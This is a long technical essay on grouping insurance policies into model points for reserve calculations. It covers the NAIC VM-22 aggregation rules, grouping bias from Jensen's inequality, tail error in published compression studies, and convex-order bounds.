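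Under the original VM-22, an insurer could combine the categories only if it managed the risks of both in an integrated process and held the assets for both in one portfolio, or in portfolios with the same strategy for matching assets to liabilities. An amendment in NAIC's 2027 package removes both conditions. Instead, an insurer that combines the categories must disclose the reserve results for each one, before and after reinsurance, along with the number of contracts and their face amounts. If it combines several parts of its model, it must also document how it divides the aggregation benefit among them.

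NAIC's Life Actuarial Task Force adopted the amendment unanimously on June 11, 2026, according to NAIC's *Life Actuarial (A) Task Force's August 10-11, 2026, Minutes* (2026). The full membership approved the 2027 package on August 14. The 51 jurisdictions that voted in favor accounted for 97.67 percent of the relevant premiums, according to NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

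The case for the amendment is that interest rates can't fall and jump at the same time, so a company with both kinds of annuity faces less risk than two companies with one kind each. But the benefit is useful only if money from one side of the business is available to the other. The old conditions gave some assurance of this. The disclosure lets a regulator see how large the benefit is, but doesn't show whether the company manages the two sides together.

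Another amendment for 2027 allows a similar benefit in life insurance and includes a formula for dividing it:

reserve for a category = its stand-alone reserve × (combined reserve ÷ sum of the stand-alone reserves)

If the figures in the table were for two categories of life insurance, their stochastic reserves would be $21.4 million and $28.6 million instead of $30 million and $40 million. The formula requires the insurer to calculate the stand-alone figures, which show how large the benefit is. The net premium reserve, which is calculated policy by policy, limits the benefit. If the net premium reserves in the first category added up to $25 million, the insurer would have to hold about $25 million for it, not $21.4 million.

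VM-22 applies to contracts issued from 2026 on, and regulators are now working out how insurers could apply it to older ones. At the August meeting, the Academy proposed that insurers report the aggregation benefit for each older block of business and for all of them together. The American Council of Life Insurers asked regulators not to duplicate tests that other rules already require. NAIC also records that Mike Yanacheak, who represented Iowa, was concerned that reserves could fall dramatically and regulators would have to explain this to insurance customers and the public.

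### Applying the rules to two portfolios

An insurer deciding whether to group could go through these steps:

1. Find out which policies the rules allow it to combine in a reported figure, and never let a model point cross those boundaries.
2. Multiply the number of policies by the number of scenarios and the number of repeat runs, and work out the time and cost.
3. If the full calculation is affordable, value every policy.
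4. If it isn't, group the policies and compare the result with at least one full run, for each segment as well as in total.
5. Repeat the comparison when markets or the mix of policies change.

A US insurer with 500,000 term life policies that pass the test for skipping the stochastic reserve would need the formula reserve and the deterministic reserve, which requires one projection per policy. At 10,000 projections a second, the deterministic reserve would take 50 seconds, and 40 repeat runs would take just over half an hour. The insurer would have no reason to group the policies, even though they are similar enough to group easily. A European insurer with the same portfolio would struggle to argue that valuing each policy was an undue burden. Grouping might still help with a business plan that needs reserves at hundreds of future dates, and WTW notes that some internal exercises need less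 accuracy than published accounts.

Now suppose the insurer has 100,000 universal life policies with secondary guarantees. Universal life insurance takes the cost of cover out of the customer's account. The secondary guarantee keeps the cover in force even if the account runs out, provided the customer has met certain conditions, such as paying a minimum amount in premiums. The insurer therefore has to project each account month by month, which we assume limits it to only 1,000 projections a second. With 1,000 scenarios, one full run takes about 28 hours. That is practical once or twice a year, but 40 runs would take more than six weeks. With 2,000 model points in place of the 100,000 policies, a run takes 33 minutes.

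The insurer builds the 2,000 model points and compares their results with those of one full run. The figures are each segment's contribution to the CTE 70, in millions of dollars.

| Segment | Every policy | Model points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded accounts | 600 | 612 | +12 |
| Nearly empty accounts | 400 | 373 | −27 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **985** | **−15** |

The total is 1.5 percent too low, which is within the 2 percent guideline. But if the insurer's own standard of materiality is 1 percent of the reserve, the model fails the US test. The reserve for nearly empty accounts is almost 7 percent too low, but the total hides part of this because an error in the opposite direction partly offsets it. The guarantees on these policies are the most likely to cost the insurer money. WTW warns that careless compression can easily lose this risk, and names universal life with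 secondary guarantees as one of the products where this happens.

The insurer can also value some policies one by one and group the rest. Suppose 8,000 of the accounts are nearly empty. It could value those individually and use 2,000 model points for the other 92,000. Each run would then take about 2 hours and 50 minutes, and 40 runs would take less than five days. If the error for the well-funded accounts stayed at $12 million, the total would be $1,012 million, which is 1.2 percent too high. The US test allows this, but a European insurer would still have to argue that the result was approximately the same as valuing every policy individually.

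Insurers also need to update the list of nearly empty accounts regularly. If investment returns fall and customers don't pay more in premiums, some well-funded accounts will start to run low. Their guarantees will become more expensive, but an insurer using an outdated list will still value them with model points it chose when the guarantees were cheap.

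## The error that grouping introduces

Suppose an insurer groups policies by averaging some detail *x*, such as the customer's age or the size of the fund, and let *f*(*x*) be the cost of a policy with that detail. The true cost per policy is the average of *f*(*x*) over the group, but the model point gives *f* of the average *x*. The grouping error is the difference between the two, and it depends on the shape of *f*.

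If *f* is a straight line, there is no gap. For example, suppose a policy costs $50 a year to run plus 1 percent of its fund. Policies with funds of $10,000 and $30,000 cost $150 and $350, and two policies with the average fund of $20,000 cost $250 each, so the total is $500 either way. This would also be true of a thousand policies with very different funds. (An average AI test score is linear in the item scores, so averaging them adds no error of this kind.)

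Kiermayer and Weiß point out that an insurer that uses average contracts as model points implicitly assumes that every detail of the contract has a linear effect. This can fail even in simple cases, because some details are multiplied together. The expected cost of a year's life cover is the sum insured times the chance of dying. A $50,000 policy with a 0.2 percent chance costs $100, and a $150,000 policy with a 1 percent chance costs $1,500, for a total of $1,600. If the insurer replaces them with two average policies, each for $100,000 with a 0.6 percent chance, the total is only $1,200. If it weights the chance of dying by the sum insured, the average chance becomes 0.8 percent and the total is $1,600 again. Wininger (2011), in *Inforce Data Compression Methods for Actuarial Modeling*, similarly weights customers' ages by account value when averaging them for variable annuities.

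### Jensen's inequality

Weighting can't fix a cost that curves. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The cost of a guarantee is convex in the size of the fund: it is zero for large funds and rises as the fund falls below the promised amount. Jensen's inequality states that for any convex *f*:

*f*(average *x*) ≤ average of *f*(*x*)

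This holds because a straight line can touch the graph at the average *x* without going above it anywhere. Every policy costs at least as much as the line's height at that policy's *x*. Because the line is straight, its average height over the group equals its height at the average *x*, which is the cost of the average policy. The average cost of the group is therefore at least the cost of the average policy.

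An insurer that averages the inputs of convex guarantees can therefore understate their cost but never overstate it, so errors in different groups add up instead of cancelling. Dattani and colleagues describe the results as "systematically biased in one direction", and companies have measured such biases in real portfolios. If some feature makes the cost concave (curving the other way), the average policy overstates it.

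### How large the error is

For a smooth curve, there is a simple approximation for the error per policy:

true cost − grouped cost ≈ ½ × *f*″ × variance of *x* within the group

Here *f*″ is the second derivative at *m*, the average *x*, and measures how sharply the curve bends. The formula comes from approximating the curve near *m* by *f*(*m*) + *f*′(*m*)(*x* − *m*) + ½*f*″(*m*)(*x* − *m*)². The deviations *x* − *m* average to zero over the group, so the middle term disappears. The average of (*x* − *m*)² is the variance.

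Suppose the chance of dying rises by 10 percent with each year of age, which is roughly right for much of adult life. Then *f*″ is about 0.9 percent of *f*, and the error is about 0.45 percent of the cost for each unit of variance. If customers are spread evenly over a five-year age band, the variance is 2 and the model understates the cost of a year's cover by about 1 percent. A ten-year band has a variance of 8.25 and an error of about 4 percent, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the error.

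Wininger asked an audience of actuaries how finely to group 10 million annuity customers by date of birth: by year, quarter, month, week or day. On the same assumption, grouping by year would understate the first year's deaths by about 0.04 percent. Grouping by month would reduce the error to about 0.0003 percent but require twelve times as many groups. Grouping by year is probably fine for this purpose.

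Reducing the error is much harder when policies differ in several ways. To halve the width of every group, an insurer needs twice as many groups if policies differ in one way, but 32 times as many if they differ in five. Kiermayer and Weiß described each of their term life contracts with five details. When they reduced the number of model points from 100 to 10, the groups became more mixed and K-means became much less accurate, while the accuracy of their neural-network method stayed fairly stable.

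The approximation fails when the curve has a corner, as a guarantee's payoff does at maturity. The insurer pays nothing if the fund is above the guaranteed amount, and a dollar for every dollar the fund is below it. *f*″ is zero on both sides of the corner, where the curve is straight, and doesn't exist at the corner itself. The formula therefore gives an error of zero or no answer, even when the true error is large.

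The starting fund at which the guarantee begins to pay differs between scenarios, so averaging over many scenarios smooths out the corner. The approximation can then work for the mean cost, provided the policies in a group differ little compared with the range of market outcomes. It still can't be trusted for a single scenario, or for a conditional tail expectation (CTE) that depends on only a few scenarios.

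### Two policies with different guarantees

An insurer has two policies, each with a fund of 100. One guarantees 60 at maturity and the other guarantees 140. In its model, the insurer replaces them with two copies of the average policy, which has a fund of 100 and a guarantee of 100. The table shows what the insurer owes at maturity, ignoring interest and fees.

| Market | Each fund | True shortfall | Grouped shortfall | Error |
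|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 40% | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up 20% | 120 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Flat | 100 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Down 30% | 70 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Down 50% | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If markets are flat, the insurer owes 40 on the larger guarantee. The other policy's fund holds 40 more than the insurer guaranteed, but that surplus belongs to the customer. The grouped model subtracts the surplus from the shortfall, so it calculates that the insurer owes nothing.

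The error is largest when the fund is halfway between the two guarantees. It shrinks as the fund moves toward either guarantee and is zero outside the range between them. After a 50 percent fall, both guarantees pay, so the policies are on the same straight part of the curve and grouping is exact.

The grouped model can therefore be more accurate in a crash than in a normal market. If the five scenarios are equally likely, the true mean is 46 and the grouped mean is 32, which is 30 percent too low. But CTE 80, which here is the result in the worst scenario, is 100 in both models.

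This depends on where the guarantees are. Suppose they had been 20 and 60 instead, with an average of 40. Neither guarantee would pay anything in the first four scenarios, and both models would correctly show zero. In the worst scenario, the 50 percent fall, the insurer would owe 10 on the larger guarantee, but the grouped model would still show zero. It would therefore miss the entire cost of the guarantees.

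An insurer can avoid much of this error by grouping policies whose guarantees are similar relative to their funds, but the groups may not stay suitable. Wininger gives the example of a company that in 2006 sorted its annuities by a ratio of the amount at risk. It used narrow bands between 0.8 and 1.25 and put everything above 1.25 into one group. After the financial crisis, the average ratio rose to 1.2. Many policies would then be in or near the top group, so the company would need new bands.

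### Bias and noise

The errors in the table are all zero or negative, so the model is biased. Errors that vary around zero are noise, which, unlike bias, tends to shrink when an insurer adds up many groups or averages many scenarios. Suppose an insurer has 400 groups of equal cost. If each group's error is independent and typically about 5 percent in either direction, the error in the total is typically about 0.25 percent. If the estimate for every group is 5 percent too low, the total is also 5 percent too low.

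Freedman and Reynolds saw this kind of noise in their 250-point model of variable annuities. The model was noticeably off in some scenarios, presumably because certain funds did unusually well or badly in them, but averaging over many scenarios smoothed out these deviations.

A noisy model can give a better answer than an exact one if it lets the insurer run more scenarios. Dattani and colleagues describe a full model that estimates a value to within 2 percent using 1,000 scenarios. In the same computing time, a model with 99 percent compression could run 100,000 scenarios and reduce that uncertainty to about 0.2 percent. This works only if the small model is unbiased and closely follows the full one. If it is 1 percent too low in every scenario, running more scenarios will reduce the uncertainty without correcting that error.

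Noise can also become bias when an insurer picks out the worst scenarios. Suppose two scenarios each truly cost $100 million, but the model estimates one at $110 million and the other at $90 million. The mean is still right, but CTE 50, which uses only the worse of the two, is $10 million too high. This bias is small when the noise is small compared with the real differences between scenarios.

An insurer can check for bias by running both models through a set of test scenarios and comparing the results. If the small model's results are consistently low, Dattani and colleagues suggest adding the average shortfall to them. Wininger warns that this may be a linear fix for a nonlinear problem. In the two-policy example, the average error is −14. Adding 14 to every scenario corrects the mean but raises CTE 80 from the correct 100 to 114, because the small model already had the worst scenario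 right.

### A poorly chosen representative

An insurer that uses a real policy as its model point, instead of an average one, can get a different kind of error. The true shortfall on the two policies is 40 in a flat market, 70 after a 30 percent fall and 100 after a 50 percent fall. Two copies of the policy that guarantees 60 give 0, 0 and 20, and two copies of the policy that guarantees 140 give 80, 140 and 180. These errors are larger than the average policy's in most of these cases, and they don't disappear in a crash.

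The errors can also go in either direction. Jensen's inequality compares the average policy with the group, but a real policy chosen to represent the group may cost more or less than the average one. If the choice is largely arbitrary, the errors may cancel across many groups. A rule that always favors expensive policies would make the total too high.

Cluster modeling chooses representative policies by their results instead of averaging inputs, so it avoids the bias that averaging introduces. But a group may not contain a typical policy. In a flat market, our two policies cost 0 and 40, and neither is close to the average of 20.

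Dattani and colleagues mention a variation that corrects for this. If the representatives chosen so far cost too much in total, the program looks for a slightly cheaper one in the next group. This improves the total because the errors cancel, but the policy chosen for the next group may be less typical of it.

### Why matching totals don't prove a good fit

Actuaries commonly check a grouped model by comparing its opening totals, such as reserves and account values, with the real ones. Wininger calls matching these control totals the minimum check and notes that a mismatch may indicate bad data or a faulty calculation. But a model can match them and still be badly wrong. In our example, the two policies together have funds of 200 and guarantees of 200, as does the grouped model, but in a flat market the policies have a combined shortfall of 40 and the grouped model has none. An insurer that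 adds up the funds and guarantees in each group will always match those totals, however different the policies are.

Freedman and Reynolds likewise warn that a close match to the opening balance sheet doesn't guarantee accurate projections of income. They later tested a cluster model that estimated the market value of an insurer's liabilities. For every $10,000 in customers' accounts, the full model gave a value of $9,896 and the cluster model $9,899. After a large fall in share prices, the value dropped by $2,395 in the full model and $2,412 in the cluster model. The cluster model was therefore off by $3 on the opening value and by $17 on the drop. The $17 is less than 1 percent of the drop, but on $10 billion of accounts it amounts to $17 million. Freedman and Reynolds suggested that such a company might use the cluster model for changes in insurance assumptions and keep the full model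 for economic shocks.

A total can also match because errors in its parts offset each other. In Freedman and Reynolds's 250-point model, the total account value of about $17.6 billion was accurate to within 0.2 percent. The model put one fund at $439 million instead of $742 million, but an excess of $371 million in another fund helped to offset the shortage. If the understated fund lost 40 percent while the others stayed level, customers would lose $297 million, but the model would show a loss of $176 million.

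Dattani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their European portfolio of endowments and annuities. Their cluster model matched the net present value of all the cash flows to within 0.04 percent, or about €5 million, even though one component, taxable income and gains, was €93 million too high. The net value also stayed within 0.1 percent in the four stress scenarios they had used to build the model, so the component errors offset each other in those scenarios too. But they had set the program to give the net value the most weight in every scenario.

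Scenarios that the insurer didn't use to build the model are a harder test. For the same portfolio, the replicating-policies method's typical error in net value was still small in new scenarios, at 0.88 percent, but that was more than a thousand times its error of 0.00078 percent in the scenarios used to build it. Cluster modeling had a larger error in the original scenarios, at 0.053 percent, but a smaller one in the new scenarios, at 0.36 percent.

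Even when a model is tested on new scenarios, it matters which scenarios have the errors. Dattani and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows errors above 2 percent in at most 5 percent of test scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, a model could pass while badly misstating the worst 50, the only ones used to calculate CTE 95.

### Ferri's risk functional

An insurer could instead choose model points by how well they follow the portfolio as conditions change. Ferri (2020), in *Infinite Dimensional Portfolio Representation as Applied to Model Points Selection*, defines the best model points this way for interest-rate risk. Let *V*ₜ be the gap at time *t* between the discounted values of the portfolio and the model points. The best model points are those that minimize

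∫₀¹ E[(*V*ₜ − E[*V*ₜ])²] d*t*

where E is the average over possible paths of interest rates. This is the variance of the gap, averaged over one year. Ferri calls it a risk functional, which means that it takes a whole set of model points and gives a single number for the risk of using them.

Suppose an insurer owes two payments, one in 10 years and one in 30, each with a present value of 100 at an interest rate of 4 percent. It wants to replace them with a single payment. It can set the amount of that payment so that the present value is 200, whatever date it picks.

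| Model | Value at 4% | Value at 3% | Value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both payments | 200 | 243.8 | 165.9 |
| One payment in 10 years | 200 | 220.3 | 181.7 |
| One payment in 20 years | 200 | 242.6 | 165.2 |
| One payment in 30 years | 200 | 267.2 | 150.1 |

All three replacements match at the start, but only the 20-year payment stays close when rates change. Its present value is slightly too low whether rates rise or fall. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because present value is a convex function of the payment date.

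Ferri's example is a portfolio of whole life policies, which pay out whenever the customer dies, held by people aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. A policy at one age has to represent them all. Ferri tried every age from 20 to 80, scaling the policy each time so that its opening value equaled the portfolio's, and the risk still varied with the age chosen.

The scaling is important because the formula subtracts the average gap. Without the scaling, a model that was always $5 million too low would get a perfect score, since its gap never varies. Under Ferri's pricing assumptions, a gap that starts at zero has an average of zero throughout the year, so the functional becomes the mean squared gap, which would include any constant error.

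Kiermayer and Weiß define the best grouping differently, as the one that minimizes the error in the results the insurer chooses, such as reserves in each future year. Those results often depend on fixed assumptions, such as a single interest rate, so Kiermayer and Weiß advise testing the grouping under other assumptions. Ferri's definition includes changing interest rates but not other risks or deaths in the first year.

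Ferri's functional also gives a $10 million gap the same weight in a mild scenario as in a disastrous one, and whether the model is too high or too low. An insurer that cares mainly about the worst scenarios could target the CTE instead, as Denuit and Trufin (2015) do in *Model points and Tail-VaR in life insurance*. According to Kiermayer and Weiß, this approach gives lower and upper bounds on the portfolio's risk.

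## Grouping error in tail-heavy portfolios

A portfolio is tail-heavy if its cost comes mainly from a few bad scenarios or a few policies. Model points can represent bad scenarios well, but unusual policies are harder to represent because grouping can remove them from the model.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 identical annuities. Each costs nothing in 95 of 100 scenarios and $2,000 in the other five, so the insurer's CTE 95 is $20 million. A single model point with a scale factor of 10,000 gives the correct total cost in every scenario.

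A second insurer also has 10,000 annuities, but 9,950 of them never cost anything. The other 50 have an old, generous guarantee and cost $400,000 each in the same five scenarios. This insurer's total cost is the same as the first insurer's in every scenario, so its CTE 95 is the same too. But if none of its model points is one of those 50 policies, the model's CTE 95 is zero.

In the 95 good scenarios, the 50 policies look just like the others. A program calibrated only on such scenarios would merge them with the rest, as with policy E in the earlier example, unless they had their own segment.

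Published tests usually give the error for a whole portfolio at several CTE levels, so they are much better evidence of how accurate grouping is in bad scenarios than of how accurate it is for unusual policies.

### The Society of Actuaries study

*Model Efficiency Study Results* (Rosner, 2011) covers six ways to speed up insurers' calculations, two of which group policies. Rosner, of the consultancy Ernst & Young, led the study for the Society of Actuaries, a North American professional body. Twelve companies volunteered, and each tested about two of the techniques on its own business. Five tried cluster modeling, Milliman's method of merging policies that have similar results.

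One company removed about 96 percent of the policies from a block of variable annuities and measured the error at four levels.

| Measure | Average error |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8% |
| CTE 70 | 1.5% |
| CTE 90 | 2.7% |
| CTE 95 | 4.2% |

The error at CTE 95 was about five times the error at the mean. The main reason is probably that the model was wrong in the same direction in many similar scenarios, in which case running more scenarios wouldn't help much. Some of the difference could be chance, because CTE 95 averages only a twentieth of the scenarios, so random errors cancel less. But chance is unlikely to explain most of it, because the companies that tested several CTE levels used at least 1,000 scenarios, and independent errors would have to be about 25 percent in a typical scenario to leave an error of 0.8 percent in the average of 1,000.

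Another company compressed a block of variable annuities to different degrees. Rosner doesn't specify whether the resulting errors are for the mean or for a CTE.

| Compression ratio | Model points per 10,000 policies | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,000 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 1,500 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 500 | 4.7% |
| 98% | 200 | 8.7% |
| 99% | 100 | 14.1% |

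Raising compression from 70 to 80 percent removed a third of the remaining policies without increasing the error, but going from 98 to 99 percent halved the model points and raised the error by more than half. Nagi and colleagues use the term over-clustering for compression beyond what the data supports, which forces the program to merge policies that differ significantly.

The point at which this happens depends on the portfolio. The smallest error in the study's cluster tests, 0.5 percent, was for a block with 99.9 percent compression. A block with only 86.8 percent compression had an error of 4.3 percent at CTE 90. So an insurer can't use another company's results to choose a safe compression ratio.

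Rosner also looked at the direction of the errors for the two companies that supplied many results. One company's errors were mostly positive and the other's were mostly negative. Both blocks therefore had some bias, but the study gives no reason to expect cluster modeling to always err in the same direction.

The samples behind these results were small, and Rosner's team did not audit the companies' figures. Milliman, one of the twelve companies, sells cluster modeling as part of its software, and the cluster tests used that software. Craig Reynolds, who helped develop the method at Milliman, chaired the group that oversaw the study.

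The study also tested grouping scenarios instead of policies, which was much less accurate in the tail. One company cut the number of scenarios by 79 percent. For one block of annuities, the error was 1.1 percent at CTE 70 and 8.0 percent at CTE 90. For another, it was 10.7 percent and 41.7 percent. If 1,000 equally likely scenarios are reduced to 210 with roughly equal weights, CTE 90 depends on only about 21 scenarios. An insurer that groups policies keeps all 1,000 scenarios.

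### Why another method showed no such pattern

Three companies tested what Rosner calls replicating liabilities, a method closely related to replicating policies. The errors did not seem to depend on how far into the tail the companies measured.

| Company | Mean | CTE 70 | CTE 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| B | not given | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| C | 8.6% | not given | not given |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 8 percent of Company B's scenarios produced a shortfall, and the measure it used normally counts every other scenario as zero. Suppose 80 of 1,000 scenarios have shortfalls that add up to $800 million. CTE 90 divides this total by 100 scenarios, and CTE 70 divides it by 300. A model that overstates the total by 5.1 percent must therefore overstate both CTEs by 5.1 percent, as long as the model also has shortfalls in no more than 10 percent of scenarios.

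Company C measured only the mean, and it compared its results with its existing grouped model instead of a full run. The only remaining evidence comes from Company A, which started with just 3,500 cells. Its results show that a grouped model can be about as accurate at CTE 90 as at the mean, but one company isn't enough to show that this is typical.

Company B's 5.1 percent error was also small in dollars, at about 0.01 percent of starting assets, and the company was happy with it. One block in the cluster tests had an error of 23.8 percent, mainly because its average profit was close to zero, so even a small dollar error was a large percentage of it. Rosner recommends that companies decide in advance how large a dollar error must be to matter to them.

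### Milliman's variable annuities

Freedman and Reynolds published a case in 2008 that seems to show the opposite of the Society of Actuaries result. They reduced 210,000 variable annuities to 250 model points and compared this model with the company's existing 9,000-cell model over 1,000 scenarios. The table shows the company's surplus after 30 years in millions of dollars. Here the worst scenarios are those with the lowest surplus.

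| Measure | 250 model points | 9,000 cells | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 965 | 1,058 | 93 |
| CTE 75 | −28 | 21 | 49 |
| CTE 90 | −548 | −515 | 32 |
| CTE 95 | −981 | −939 | 42 |
| CTE 99 | −1,909 | −1,879 | 30 |

(The gap at CTE 90 differs from the other two figures by 1 because of rounding.)

The gap is $93 million at the mean but only $30 million at CTE 99. It is 9 percent of the larger model's result at the mean, more than 200 percent at CTE 75 and less than 2 percent at CTE 99. The CTE 75 percentage is so high because the surplus there is close to zero. The present value of the $93 million is about 0.2 percent of the customers' opening account value.

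But both models are simplified, and most of the average gap between them came from the larger one. When Freedman and Reynolds tested the original policies, they found the 9,000-cell model was about $70 million too high on average. The 250-point model was therefore only about $23 million too low, even though it had one thirty-sixth as many cells. The company had built the larger model by traditional grouping, which is hard to do well for variable annuities.

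They also ran all the policies through the 100 worst scenarios. The 250-point model was closer to the full results than the 9,000-cell model. A third model, with 50 points, followed the larger models fairly well over the whole range of scenarios, but in the worst 100 it was apparently too far off to be useful. An insurer that checked only the results for the whole range could have accepted it.

Freedman and Reynolds used the 9,000-cell model to pick the worst 100 scenarios. If that model had wrongly shown a bad scenario as mild, the test would have left it out. The 250-point model also had an advantage in the tail, because they had given profit in a falling market the largest weight when they built it.

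Their block of 1.1 million term life policies was much easier to compress. They reduced it to 300 model points and calculated the present value of profits, in millions of dollars, under five sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Every policy | 300 model points | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4,309 | 4,295 | −0.3% |
| 15% more deaths | 3,649 | 3,651 | +0.1% |
| 15% fewer deaths | 4,978 | 4,945 | −0.7% |
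| 15% more cancellations | 3,714 | 3,685 | −0.8% |
| 15% fewer cancellations | 5,251 | 5,266 | +0.3% |

Each of these model points represents about 3,700 policies on average, compared with 4,200 in the 50-point annuity model. The compression is similar, but the term life model's error never exceeded 0.8 percent. With 10,000 model points, the largest error was 0.4 percent.

Term life insurance has no market guarantee that can suddenly start to pay. If deaths rise by 15 percent, death benefits rise by about 15 percent on every policy, so policies that were similar before usually remain similar. The test was also easier, because a 15 percent change is much milder than the worst 100 of 1,000 market scenarios. Freedman and Reynolds thought the results gave some confidence that the model would work for a pandemic, but they didn't test a pandemic scenario.

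### When the benchmark is also a grouped model

Dattani and colleagues at Milliman measured errors in the tail for their portfolio of about 30,000 fixed indexed annuities with guaranteed lifetime income. The insurer invested mainly in bonds and mortgages. The table shows each small model's result as a percentage of the benchmark over 1,400 scenarios.

| Method | Model points | Mean | CTE 75 | CTE 98 |
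|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster modeling | 50 | 100.1% | 100.3% | 100.4% |
| Replicating policies | 30 | 100.2% | 100.6% | 101.3% |
| Both methods combined | 50 | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.6% |

These errors are small for models with so few points, although all three methods were least accurate at CTE 98, which depends on the worst 28 scenarios. The results were noisier for shorter periods within the 30-year projection.

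Dattani and colleagues used a cluster model with 90 percent compression as the benchmark, because running every policy through 1,400 scenarios took too long. The table therefore leaves out any error in the benchmark. If the benchmark were 1 percent too low at CTE 98, the 50-point cluster model would be about 0.6 percent too low, not 0.4 percent too high. If the benchmark's compression had merged a small group of unusual policies into other groups, the comparison wouldn't show it.

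Dattani and colleagues write that insurers usually compress by 90 to 95 percent for regular reporting, and that the resulting reserves are typically within 1 percent of a full calculation. If this benchmark was that accurate, the small models are still good, but the benchmark's error could be larger than most of the differences in the table. In the 2008 case, the larger model had most of the error, which Freedman and Reynolds discovered only because they tested the original policies.

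### A comparison with other clustering methods

In *Nonparametric and Model-based Clustering Approaches to Data Compression for Analysing Actuarial Data*, O'Hagan and Ferrari (2015) could compare grouped results with full runs. They reduced 110,000 variable annuities to between 50 and 5,000 model points using Milliman's method and several alternatives. One alternative was Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds the least variance within groups. Another was k-medoids, which resembles K-means but uses a real policy as the center of each group.

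The alternatives reproduced the portfolio's totals more accurately than Milliman's method. With 50 model points, Milliman's method had an error score of 15.48, compared with 3.56 for a method that models each group of policies as a normal distribution. With 2,500 points, the scores were 0.92 for Milliman's method and 0.17 for Ward's. Milliman's error score rose slightly to 1.05 with 5,000 points, so adding model points doesn't always reduce the error.

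O'Hagan and Ferrari then ran the 2,500-point models through 1,000 scenarios not used for clustering. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare each model's distribution of the cost of a guaranteed minimum income with that of the full portfolio. The test compares the share of scenarios that fall below each cost in the two models and finds the largest difference. A *p*-value near 1 means that the distributions are very similar by this measure. The *p*-value was 1.000 for Ward's method, 0.888 for k-medoids and 0.181 for Milliman's method.

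A *p*-value of 0.181 is too high to conclude that the distributions differ, but Ward's method clearly fits better. The test is a poor check on the tail, though. Suppose a model is exactly right in 990 scenarios but gives half the true cost in the worst 10. The shares can then differ by at most 1 percentage point, and the *p*-value still rounds to 1.000. CTE 99, which averages those 10 scenarios, would be 50 percent too low. O'Hagan and Ferrari also plotted the 200 lowest and 200 highest results for each model, which checks more directly for this kind of error.

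The published version of the research, *Model-Based and Nonparametric Approaches to Clustering for Data Compression in Actuarial Applications* (O'Hagan and Ferrari, 2016), also used weighted sums of squared differences and again found that the new methods were more accurate. The study is unlikely to have been biased against Milliman's method, because Milliman supplied the data and O'Hagan and Ferrari's conference abstract, *A Model-Based Clustering Approach to Data Reduction for Actuarial Modelling*, describes the work as done in association with Freedman and Reynolds.

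### Using convex order to control the tail

Grouping can also distort the tail when the policies' costs don't depend on markets. Suppose one policy has a 20 percent chance of costing $100 and another never costs anything. An insurer might replace them with two independent policies that each have a 20 percent chance of costing $50. The mean total cost stays at $20, but the chance of a $100 total falls from 20 percent to 4 percent because both policies would have to pay.

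The insurer could also give each policy a 10 percent chance of costing $100, as if it had picked each policy's type at random. The mean total is again $20, but the total now has a 1 percent chance of being $200.

| Measure | Average policies | True portfolio | Randomly picked policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| CTE 80 | $60 | $100 | $100 |
| CTE 95 | $90 | $100 | $120 |
| CTE 99 | $100 | $100 | $200 |

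The true CTE is at least the CTE from the average policies and at most the CTE from the randomly picked ones. *A comparison between homogeneous and heterogeneous portfolios* (2001) derives lower and upper bounds of this kind for portfolios of independent risks. Unlike the error in Jensen's inequality, this error leaves the mean exactly right, so an insurer that checked only the mean would not notice it.

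Mathematicians describe this relationship with convex order. A random cost *X* is smaller than another random cost *Y* in convex order if, for every convex function *f* for which the averages exist,

E[*f*(*X*)] ≤ E[*f*(*Y*)]

where E is the average over all outcomes. Frostig and Denuit (2005), in *Monotonicity Results for Portfolios with Heterogeneous Claims Arrival Processes*, explain how this relates to the CTE. If *X* is smaller than *Y* in convex order, the two have the same mean, and the CTE of *X* is no higher than that of *Y* at any level. The reverse is also true. An insurer that can prove a convex order between its portfolio and a simpler one therefore knows the direction of the error at every CTE level without running any scenarios.

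Denuit and Trufin use convex order to bound the effect of grouping on the CTE. Their bounds build on Frostig's earlier work, according to Kiermayer and Weiß. If the lower and upper bounds are close together, the insurer can group safely. Otherwise, it needs smaller groups or a full calculation.

The bounds for independent risks are most useful for deaths and other events that affect customers separately. They don't cover guarantees that all become expensive in the same market crash.

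It also matters which details the insurer averages. *Heterogeneity and the need for capital in the individual model* (2006) found that spreading out the chances of a claim lowers the capital an insurer needs, while greater uncertainty about claim amounts raises it. Two small examples show how averaging can have opposite effects:

- Two policies each pay $100, with chances of 10 and 30 percent. The CTE 80 is $115. If both chances are 20 percent, it is $120, so averaging the chances overstates the tail.
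- Two policies each have a 20 percent chance of paying, one $100 and the other $300. The CTE 80 is $320. If both pay $200, it is $240, so averaging the amounts understates the tail.

Even a correct CTE at every level doesn't show how the cost is distributed among policies. Frostig and Denuit show this for claims that arrive independently at a constant average rate. Suppose every claim is for $100. One portfolio has two policies that each average one claim a year. The other has one policy that averages two claims a year and one that never claims. The total cost has the same distribution in both, so the CTE is the same at every level. But each year's more expensive policy costs an average of about $152 in the first portfolio and $200 in the second. A reinsurer that agreed to cover that policy would have to charge more for the second portfolio.

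### Protecting the tail

The most direct remedy is to calibrate on bad scenarios. Freedman and Reynolds did this for their variable annuities, and the 250-point model was accurate in the worst scenarios. But they didn't publish a version with equal weights, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy came from the extra weight on the falling market. Rosner suggests that companies needing more accurate tail results add calibration scenarios, but doesn't report testing whether this helps.

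The closest evidence comes from one company in the Society of Actuaries study. It first grouped policies by many of their recorded details as well as by their calibration results. When it dropped many of the details, its results improved significantly. A company testing replicating liabilities also found that its model became more accurate when it matched account values by ten-year age band instead of at every age. A small model can match only a limited number of things, and matching unimportant ones can make it match the important ones less accurately.

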